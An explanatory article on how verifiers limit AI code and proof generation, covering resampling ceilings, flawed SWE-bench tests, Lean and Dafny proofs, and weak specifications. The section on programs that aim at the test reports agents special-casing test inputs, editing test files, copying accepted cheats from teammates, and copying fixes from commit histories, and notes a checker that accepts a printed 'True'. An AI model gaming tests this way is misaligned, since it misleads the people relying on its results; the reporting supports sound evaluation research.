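False acceptances limit what repeated sampling can achieve. Suppose a generator writes a right program with probability p. Right programs always pass the tests, and wrong ones pass with probability b. An attempt produces a right program that passes with probability p, and a wrong program that passes with probability (1 − p)b. Otherwise the program fails, and the system tries again under the same conditions. The chance that an accepted program is right is therefore

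p / (p + (1 − p)b).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. With p = 0.2 and b = 0.05, an accepted program is right with probability 0.2/0.24, or 83%. More attempts only make it more likely that the system accepts something:

| Attempts allowed | Returns a right program | Returns a wrong program | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 4.0% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 12.4% | 25.4% |
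| 10 | 78.0% | 15.6% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 83.0% | 16.6% | 0.4% |

A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt outperforms this system, no matter how many programs the weaker model writes.

The same unit tests can be adequate for one model and of little use for another, because the reliability of accepted programs also depends on how often the model writes correct ones. Suppose correct programs always pass and wrong programs pass with probability b. Passing the tests then multiplies the odds that a program is right by 1/b, which is 20 when b = 0.05. If a fraction p = 0.2 of a model's programs are right, the odds rise from 1:4 to 5:1, so about 83% of its accepted programs are right. If p = 0.01, the odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, so only about 17% are right.

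False rejections also lower the ceiling. If the tests in the example also rejected half of the right programs, an accepted program would be right with probability 0.1/0.14, or 71%. With a sound verifier, such as a proof checker for a formal statement, b is zero, so the ceiling is 100% even if the verifier rejects some right programs.

### The same tests with weaker models

Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks that other researchers had extended with many more tests. Stroebl's team used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether the accepted programs were right. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. They dropped tasks on which the extended tests appeared to be faulty.

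The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. This relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For some weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so even unlimited attempts could not raise their accuracy to GPT-4o's single-attempt level.

The formula predicts such a pattern even if every model's wrong programs are equally likely to pass, because a lower p means a lower ceiling. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. The share of accepted programs that are wrong cannot distinguish between these explanations.

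Poor tests on some tasks caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong. In a small sample, the wrong programs contained faulty logic, mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, or ran too slowly on large inputs. They also followed instructions about naming and comments less closely than correct programs.

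The extended tests sometimes reject correct programs. Some HumanEval tasks do not specify the result for an empty list, yet the extended tests require a particular one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that the extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of such programs were wrong. If the same holds for the programs in the resampling study, the true ceilings are higher than the measured ones, though still below 100%.

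### Why a late success is riskier

An incorrect program that passes its tests may be worse than no program, because someone may use it. Stroebl and colleagues therefore assigned a value of 1 to each accepted correct program, a penalty to each accepted incorrect one, and 0 to returning no program. They ignored the cost of computing. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. The best limit was often below ten in other settings, and when the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model.

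The result varied between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong programs rose only gradually with more attempts, so the best limit on attempts was much higher when wrong programs did little harm. The researchers found no explanation for the difference.

There is a best number of attempts because problems differ in difficulty, even though every attempt at a given problem has the same chance of success. Easy problems get a passing program within a few attempts and need no more, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

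The study includes a simple model of this, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of the problems are easy, and the generator is right on 87% of its attempts at them. The other 42% are hard, and it is right on 13%. The tests accept all right programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following figures:

| Attempt | Hard problems among those still open | Right programs among those accepted on this attempt |
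|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 99% | 38% |

The last column approaches 37%, the ceiling for hard problems alone: 0.13/(0.13 + 0.87 × 0.25).

Another attempt is worth making only if a program accepted on that attempt is right often enough. If a wrong program costs C times what a right one is worth, the share of right programs has to exceed

C/(1 + C).

With C = 1, the threshold is 50%, so two attempts are best in this example. With C = 4, the threshold is 80%, so the system should stop after one attempt. With C = 6, it is 86%, and even the first attempt does more harm than good on average. A developer who cannot estimate these values can still record how many attempts each program took, because a program that passed on the fortieth attempt needs closer review than one that passed on the first.

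### Better tests raise the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the tests as well as the generator. If better tests reduce b from 0.05 to 0.005, the ceiling for a generator with p = 0.2 rises from 83% to 98%. The weaker model can then outperform the one that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt. In the HumanEval experiment, using the extended tests as the verifier would have removed every false acceptance the researchers counted.

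Recent attempts to improve tests have mostly used SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 issues that human reviewers had screened. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write additional tests in stages. The model first wrote tests based on the issue and the reference fix, the change that the project's developers had made. A program then identified the lines of code connected to the fix that the new tests had not run, and the model wrote tests for those lines. Finally, the model wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed the original tests, then wrote tests to reject them.

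One issue was about changing how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text at that point, so the reference fix converts it. The original test used only text passwords, so 25 fixes passed even though they left out the conversion and failed on other kinds of input, such as numbers.

The researchers applied the new tests to 11,041 fixes from the 30 best systems on the public leaderboard, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. If the stronger tests are taken as the standard, 37.8% of that system's fixes were wrong, including the 16.6% that the original tests had accepted. The original tests therefore accepted about 44% of its wrong fixes, far more than the 5% in the worked example.

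Stronger tests can also reject working fixes. Yu and colleagues inspected their tests for all 500 issues and found that the tests for 53 of them depended on details of the reference fix. They revised or removed these tests before calculating the final results. If they had instead ignored the new tests for those issues, the share of rejected fixes would have been 15%. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is a share of issues, not the share of working fixes that the tests would have rejected.

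The number of false acceptances an audit finds depends on how thorough it is. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites an earlier project, UTBoost, which found that systems could pass 5.3% of the Verified tasks without resolving the issue. When Yu and colleagues applied UTBoost's tests to the same 11,041 fixes, the tests rejected only 105.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, whose fixes passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the Verified issues. For each accepted fix, a language model then tried to write a test that the reference fix passed and the new fix failed. It found no such test for the fixes to 58.2% of the issues, so about 32% of the accepted fixes failed this audit. However, the audit rejects a fix for any difference in behaviour from the reference fix, even where the issue leaves that behaviour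 open, so some of the rejected fixes may be correct.

None of these projects reran repeated sampling with the stronger tests. They show that the original tests accept many wrong programs, but not how much a weaker model would gain from better tests.

Both methods also need a reference fix, which a user with a new problem does not have. Without one, someone has to write tests from the description alone, and model-written tests are often faulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected even the reference fix.

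*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to check programs without a reference. One language model lists the requirements using only the task description and basic information about the starting files. It never sees the candidate's account of its work, so that account cannot narrow the requirements to passing the tests the candidate was given. Other models propose checks, run them on the finished files and review the results. A fixed program combines the results into a verdict and never counts a crashed check as a pass.

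Sun and colleagues tested Agent-as-a-Verifier on 89 command-line tasks with five recorded runs each. At least one run succeeded on 86 of the tasks, and the system chose a successful run for 80. The learned scorer of Kwok and colleagues chose one for 74 with the same language model, and for about 78 in its best published configuration. Agent-as-a-Verifier's score may be somewhat inflated, because Sun and colleagues count a task as solved if a successful run ties for first place. The checks are programs, but language models choose and review them, so the system lacks the guarantees of a purely rule-based verifier.

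### Tests that reject working fixes

The hidden tests in SWE-bench come from the change that originally fixed each issue. Developers wrote them to confirm that particular fix, so they can reject other fixes that work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working fix that gives the function any other name fails immediately.

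For this audit, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details, and in 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark because the engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 had struggled with. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, and the remaining tasks may include others.

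Overly strict tests can also favour a model that remembers the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter with a specific name, and the model's written reasoning referred to the version of Django that had introduced the parameter.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for overly strict tests in the whole benchmark. Two language models read each task's description and tests, then judged whether every reasonable fix would pass. On tasks with known answers, the models flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those with sound tests. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set. The 30 best systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged Verified tasks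 and 88% of the other Verified tasks.

Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the tests and apply them to 2,186 fixes that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed. When they forced the model to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes also passed, so some of the 61% are probably wrong fixes that the loosened tests no longer catch. If all of the 61% are right, the best systems' scores should be up to 12 points higher.

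Weak tests thus inflate SWE-bench Verified scores, and overly strict tests lower them. These errors affect different fixes, so a user doesn't benefit if they cancel out in the average score. They also compound in repeated sampling, because when tests reject most of the working fixes for a problem, a larger share of the fixes they accept will be wrong.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Human engineers judged 249 of these broken, or 34% of all public tasks, while a review assisted by coding agents found 200 broken. Overly strict tests were again among the main problems. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in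 the agent-assisted review.

### Programs that aim at the test

Most of the false acceptances in the resampling study were accidents, in which a model tried to solve the task but made a mistake that the tests missed. A model can also exploit the tests instead of solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or it can change the test files.

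Accidental false acceptances and deliberate workarounds respond differently to improvements. A better generator makes fewer mistakes, so fewer wrong programs pass by accident, but it may also be better at finding ways around a test. More tests catch more accidents, but a generator that can read the new tests can produce code that gets around those too. The probability b in the formula is then no longer fixed, because it depends on whether the code is written to solve the task or only to pass the tests.

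Experiments on training with automatic rewards show that a verifier's errors can do much more harm when the model can exploit them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the verifier's verdicts for 40% of the questions. The trained model still reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without the errors. In another study, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The model learned to write the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct verifier.

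The survey also covers attempts to measure how vulnerable the tests of SWE-bench Verified are to attack. In a single attempt, an automated attacker found a fix that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks. Repeated attempts raised this to 28.5%, so repeated sampling can help a generator find weaknesses in the tests as well as correct solutions. These figures measure what an attacker can achieve, not how often ordinary coding agents exploit the tests.

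Vaid (2026) measured the behaviour directly in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions prohibited special treatment of test inputs, so an agent could pass all the tests only by breaking this rule. Agents were also told to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty.

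When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. The verifier accepted code that passed the visible tests. Adding one sentence that told the agents only this raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

In other experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier programs. Of the agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% also cheated. Labelling the cheat as rejected made copying less common but did not stop it. When another language model reviewed the programs, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

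The behaviour also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of agents cheating after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

Models differed widely in how often they cheated. When the record contained one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 agents cheated 86% of the time, up from 9% when it contained none. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

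These rates do not measure how often agents cheat in everyday work, because every problem contained a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But a search that keeps asking until a faulty test passes gives the model repeated chances to cheat. If each independent attempt has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat is 52% after 10 attempts and 77% after 20. (These figures are upper limits if the chance varies between problems.) Correct programs never pass the faulty test, so every program the search accepts is a cheat. If later attempts can see the accepted programs, the attempts are no longer independent, and cheating becomes much more common.

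Vaid recommends that a system label a program accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A generator cannot write code for inputs it has never seen, although it can still pass hidden tests by accident. But if the system reports detailed results after each attempt, the generator can gradually work out what the tests contain. Checks beyond the benchmark's own tests can also help. Sun and colleagues report that theirs identified solutions that the benchmark's grader had wrongly accepted.

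Even perfect tests cannot show how an agent arrived at its program. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A copied fix can be correct, in which case it should pass the tests and is just as useful to someone who only wants the fix. But the score is then weak evidence of how the model would do on a new issue, which has no solution to copy.

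## Machine-checked proofs: sound verifiers and wrong specifications

Unit tests run a program on a few inputs, while a proof can cover every input. A proof assistant is software that checks such proofs. Users write definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Lean, a proof assistant and programming language, checks proofs of mathematical theorems and of claims about programs in the same way. An accepted proof establishes the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem its author intended.

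### What Lean checks

Take the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd, where n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Users usually write a Lean proof as a series of commands called tactics. After each one, Lean shows what is left to prove:

| Step | Left to prove |
|---|---|
| Start | if n is odd, then n × n is odd |
| Assume n = 2k + 1 | some m satisfies n × n = 2m + 1 |
| Offer m = 2k² + 2k | (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1 |
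| Simplify both sides | nothing |

Lean does not rely on tactics being correct, because a tactic can be a long program with bugs. Each tactic has to produce a detailed proof in a simple core language, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks that proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the kernel as the trusted part of the system. If a bug in a tactic or a mistake by a language model produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it instead of accepting a false theorem.

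The generator can therefore guess freely, and a proof that took 10,000 attempts is as reliable as one that took a single attempt.

This guarantee depends on the proof being complete and on Lean checking it correctly. Users can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, and Lean will compile the rest with a warning. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on, which reveals any such gap. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, since patched, that made a bogus proof appear checked. Because Lean can have such bugs, people export the detailed proofs of important results and run them through several independently written kernels.

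### Searching for a proof

Because Lean shows what remains to be proved after each tactic, a search can proceed one tactic at a time. The generator reads the remaining goal and proposes several tactics, Lean runs them, and the search discards those that fail. The search can be beam search or best-first search. Best-first search keeps all the resulting positions in a queue and always extends the one with the highest score, so it can return to an old position when newer ones have lower scores.

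Lean cannot supply these scores because it checks only whether a tactic is legal. In the example, the generator might propose m = 2k² + k. Lean accepts this step because m can be any whole number. But the remaining goal, (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + k) + 1, is false unless k is 0, so no later tactic can prove it. To avoid such dead ends, the search needs the generator's probabilities or a learned scorer.

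A stronger model can write the whole proof at once. Lean compiles the proof and reports where it fails, and the model revises the faulty part, much as *interwhen* used compiler errors in its Lean tasks. For a long proof, a system can also split the theorem into smaller ones, called lemmas, and prove each separately. Once Lean accepts a lemma, it stays proved even if the rest of the attempt fails.

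Formal proofs tend to be long because they spell out steps that people skip. The ratio of the formal proof's length to the human proof's length is called the de Bruijn factor. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why few theorems from that field were available in Lean.

Language models have nevertheless become good at formal proofs. AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, according to a January 2026 entry on the Lean project's website.

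### Proving that loops end

Other verifiers do more of the proving themselves. The user adds claims to a program, and the verifier tries to prove them. Such a verifier can run out of time before proving a true claim, so in practice it is incomplete.

*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with an automatic verifier to prove that loops end. In one example, a loop subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y, repeating while x is positive. If y starts at −3, x grows at first, so it is not obvious that the loop stops.

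The usual proof uses a ranking function, a quantity that falls on every pass through the loop and cannot fall forever. Here x alone does not work, but −y followed by x does, because −y falls until y is positive and x falls from then on.

In their system, RAINFALL, the language model adds such quantities to the program, along with assertions that they fall as required. The system then runs three checks. The first compares the program with the original, because the model sometimes changes the code. In one example, it replaced "subtract y" with "subtract 1", and its assertions were correct for the altered loop. The second check looks for missing assertions. In another example, the model left out the requirement that x must fall in the second stage, and a loop that never ends could have satisfied the remaining assertions. Finally, the verifier, UAutomizer, tries to prove the assertions.

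On a set of 170 programs, the three checks found 3, 16 and 5 errors respectively. Most of the errors were therefore in what the model tried to prove, and a verifier that checked only the assertions could have missed them.

The main experiment used 358 C programs that do terminate, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the generator:

| Queries allowed per program | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
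| Programs proved | 302 | 321 | 331 | 332 | 333 | 333 |

PROTON, which won the termination category of a 2026 verification competition, proved 311 of these programs. RAINFALL and PROTON together proved 346, so each proved some that the other did not.

Li and colleagues also varied the feedback on the set of 170 programs. With a single query, RAINFALL proved 145. With up to six queries, it proved 155 when the model was told only that its last attempt had failed, 161 when the model also received the diagnosis, and 159 when the model received the diagnosis but not the failed attempt. Most of the gain therefore came from trying again, and the diagnosis helped a little. The comparison does not include resending the original prompt unchanged, which had worked nearly as well as feedback on several of GPT-4's planning tasks.

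Some of the remaining failures occurred because the verifier, UAutomizer, had only 60 seconds for each check. When Li and colleagues gave it ten minutes on five of the nine unsolved programs, it accepted the model's argument for three.

### Proving that hardware keeps a secret

A chip can leak a secret key if the key affects something an attacker can observe, such as how long a calculation takes. To rule this out, engineers give a solver two copies of the circuit with the same public inputs but different secrets. The solver has to prove that the observable outputs always agree. This is often slow because the solver has to reason about both copies at once.

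*SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) used the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to suggest how to break such proofs into easier parts. One kind of suggestion replaces a complicated part of the circuit with a simple summary. The solver must prove that the real part obeys the summary, and then that the outputs still agree when the summary replaces it. The other kind adds helpful facts, such as that the counters in the two copies always match. The solver must prove these facts together with the original claim.

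A false summary fails the first proof, and a true summary that leaves out something important fails the second. Either attempt takes time but cannot produce an accepted proof. A fixed program also stops the model from changing the claim or adding assumptions. Without that restriction, the model could assume the two secrets are equal, which would make the claim trivial.

Dai and colleagues tested the system on nine circuits. The table gives solver times for five of them.

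| Circuit | Solver alone | With the model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Masked multiplier | 39 s | 0.8 s |
| Secure adder | 1,224 s | 2.0 s |
| HMAC, second version | 8,020 s | 26 s |
| Ibex processor | no result in 12 hours | 56 s |
| Small cipher | no result in 12 hours | 14 s |

The secure adder has the largest reported speed-up, a factor of 603. That figure excludes the language model's time, which averaged about 25 seconds per attempt. Including one attempt reduces the factor to about 45. For the masked multiplier, little time would be saved if the model needed one attempt, and none if it needed two. For the slow proofs, the model's time hardly matters.

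The small cipher needed both kinds of suggestion. With only one of them, the solver still found no proof in 12 hours.

Error reports helped here as well. In a test with a smaller Claude model, the model's first suggestion led to an accepted proof for six of the nine circuits. For the other three, the model chose the right kind of suggestion but applied it to the wrong part of the circuit, and it corrected all three after getting the solver's feedback.

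These proofs still depend on engineers choosing what counts as secret and what an attacker can observe. For example, if they assume an attacker can observe only timing, the proof does not rule out a leak through power consumption.

### Famous theorems with Lean proofs

By late 2026, AI systems were producing Lean proofs of some of the best-known theorems in mathematics. On 1 August, OpenAI released proofs of ten results on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade, each with a Lean version. The stated computing cost for all ten was about $2,000, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

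The same month, dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that this took them eleven days. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the task was to formalize known mathematics. The agents worked from a shared graph in which each node held one theorem statement and, once Lean had accepted it, a proof. The result contains 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code, according to Anthropic.

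The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, was an open problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note, with no conventional paper.

The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17 million lines, too many for anyone to referee by reading, but computers checked them within a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. It also reports that nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

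The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. To confirm that the code proves the statement, volunteers put the statement into a separate file that uses only Mathlib, Lean's community-maintained library of mathematics. Two independent tools then compared it with the theorem Alpöge had proved. To confirm that the proof is valid, they ran several kernels on an exported copy, where malicious code in the source files could not affect the result. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

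Computers can handle the last three grounds. The first requires people who understand the mathematics.

### What people still have to read

According to the Riemann hypothesis, all zeros of the zeta function have real part ½, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A formal statement has to exclude these exceptions, or it would be false and impossible to prove. If it excluded too many points, it would be weaker than the real hypothesis, and every kernel would still accept a valid proof of it. Trying to prove a theorem can therefore reveal that its statement is too strong, but not that it is too weak.

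The risk was small for the zeta function because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. Alpöge's release also covers a wider family of functions, for which it includes its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, an unsigned web page, examines these statements clause by clause. In two of them, a single strict inequality is all that excludes genuine zeros with real part 0.

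Experts sometimes disagree about whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean version has about 230,000 lines. According to Liu, critics disputed whether its formal statement matched the informal one. A kernel cannot settle such a dispute because it checks the proof only against the formal statement.

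Definitions need as much attention as the theorem. In *MENTA v6* (González, 2025), a newcomer to a Lean forum announced a formal result about the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later, another member pointed out that a comment in the code described one line as a stub of the zeta function. A theorem about a stand-in for the zeta function can be valid without implying anything about the Riemann hypothesis.

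Naskręcki (2026), in *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 6*, treats translating a statement and proving it as separate problems. A proof checker's "green checkmark can still certify the wrong theorem", because a translation comes with no proof that it is faithful.

The same is true of software. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte, at any compression setting, returns the original. The proof covers far more cases than any test suite could. But a program that never made a file smaller could satisfy the same theorem by returning the data unchanged at both steps.

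### Proofs of too little

Sorting is the standard example of a weak specification. If the specification requires only that the output is in increasing order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input is still not enough, since the function could turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. The specification also has to require each value to appear as many times in the output as in the input.

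In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of problem occurs when a language model writes verified programs. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic verifier. A Dafny programmer writes a postcondition stating what a function must achieve, and the verifier tries to prove that the code always achieves it. Without a postcondition, Dafny still checks properties such as termination, but not whether the function returns the right result.

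The audit, published in November 2026, looks for failure at three levels. The verifier may reject the program. It may accept a program whose postconditions do not refer to the specification. Or the postconditions may refer to the specification, but the specification does not capture what the user wanted.

For the first two levels, Vempaty and colleagues reran an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of Python tasks. The model wrote each program in Dafny, and software translated it into Python.

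| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Share of accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, about 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Most of them were probably correct, since 92.6% of all the programs passed HumanEval's original tests, but the proofs provided no evidence of that.

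The likely cause is the prompt, whose worked example had no postcondition, only a list of expected results that Dafny assumes during the proof and checks when the program runs. The model seems to have copied this example, although the researchers did not test other prompts. The table therefore shows that an acceptance rate can mean little, but it does not measure how often Claude writes empty specifications in general.

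The last row also needs care because it comes from a simple syntactic test, which checks whether a postcondition mentions a function or condition defined in a separate specification file. The test rejects a useful postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result is twice x", but accepts a named condition that is always true. In one example, the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the named condition requires only that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes both Dafny and the syntactic test.

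To study the third level, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, VCG, which enforces the syntactic test on everything it counts as verified. They gave it two sets of Rust programming tasks. Hidden tests found failures in 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) on the first set and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on the second. Weak specifications may have caused these failures, but so may errors in the translation to Rust or faulty tests.

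The 1,316 programs from the second set that passed the hidden tests then went through a stricter audit. Part of the audit turned each postcondition into a small program and checked that it accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Of the 1,316 programs, 535 (41%) passed the whole audit. Some of the rest may have failed another part of the audit, but the result suggests that a program can pass every test even when its specification is too weak to guarantee correct outputs.

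The risk of proving the wrong statement is greatest when a model writes both the statement and the proof. Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements, of which 900 are faithful and 100 are too weak. If it can prove 5% of the faithful statements and half of the weak ones, it produces 45 proofs of faithful statements and 50 of weak ones. More than half of the accepted proofs are of the wrong statement, even though every proof is valid.

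### When the checking program does not match the problem

A specification can also be a short checking program. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, half of which ask for an explicit object, such as a colouring or a network, as well as a proof. A Python program checks the object, and a language model grades the proof. On these 50 problems, GPT-5.5 averaged 72.3% for the proofs alone and 68.4% once failed objects counted against it.

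One problem, from the 2020 IMO, involves two companies that run cable cars between n² stations on a mountain. The original problem covers every n, but the checking program handles only n = 33. For that case, a model must describe 1,056 cable cars for each company so that no two stations are linked by both. If the program checked the number of cars and their format but not the links, it would accept wrong answers.

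Language models helped write the instructions and the checking programs, so Zhang and colleagues audited each chain from the original problem to the code. They distinguish two kinds of fault. In the first, the task no longer matches the original problem, for example because it is easier. In the second, the task is right but the program is wrong. The program may omit a condition, or accept only answers that resemble the reference answer.

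A language model assisted with the audit, and people did the final inspection. Every program also had to accept a known correct answer. This test catches some false rejections but no false acceptances, because a program that accepts everything would pass it. Reviewers therefore had to consider whether each program would reject plausible wrong answers.

The code for the cable-car problem has another weakness. It runs the submitted answer as Python and counts a printed "True" as a pass, so an answer could pass by printing "True" itself and stopping the program. Honest attempts at the problem would not need this trick, but a search that rewards passing might find it.

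### Better specifications

Someone must review the statement being proved, which takes far less work than reviewing its proof, and the statement must not change after the review. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, built a workflow around this idea and applied it to 37 published algorithms. Claude translates each algorithm into precise steps and drafts the specification. A person reviews both, and software then locks them, along with every definition the specification depends on, because weakening a definition would weaken the specification without changing its text. Other checks reject proofs that use new axioms or unproved assumptions.

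Claude can then work on the proof with little supervision, and many of the verifications took between a few hours and a few days. The workflow suits these algorithms because the literature already defines what they should do. For ordinary business software, the reviewer may have no such definition to compare against.

The workflow also tests each specification by running the program on random inputs. This exposes a postcondition that is false for the program, but not one that is too weak. For example, a correct sorting function will satisfy the weak postcondition "the output is in increasing order" on every run.

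To find a weak specification, one has to test it on something known to be wrong. SLED-IFV uses two such controls, a deliberately false summary and a circuit with a planted leak, and the solver must find a counterexample to each. If it fails to, the set-up is faulty and the system rejects the suggestion. For the sorting function, the equivalent control is a program that returns an empty list. If the verifier accepts that program, the specification is too weak.

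The audit of VCG's postconditions tested individual outputs instead of whole programs. For the input 3, 1, 2, a good sorting specification should accept 1, 2, 3 and reject the empty list and 1, 2. Such tests are quick to run, and one wrong output can reveal a gap that would let many wrong programs through. But a computer cannot always evaluate a postcondition, for example when it refers to infinitely many numbers.

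Both methods also depend on someone thinking of the mistake to check for. A tester who tries the empty list but never a list with repeated values would approve a specification that lets the sorting function drop duplicates.
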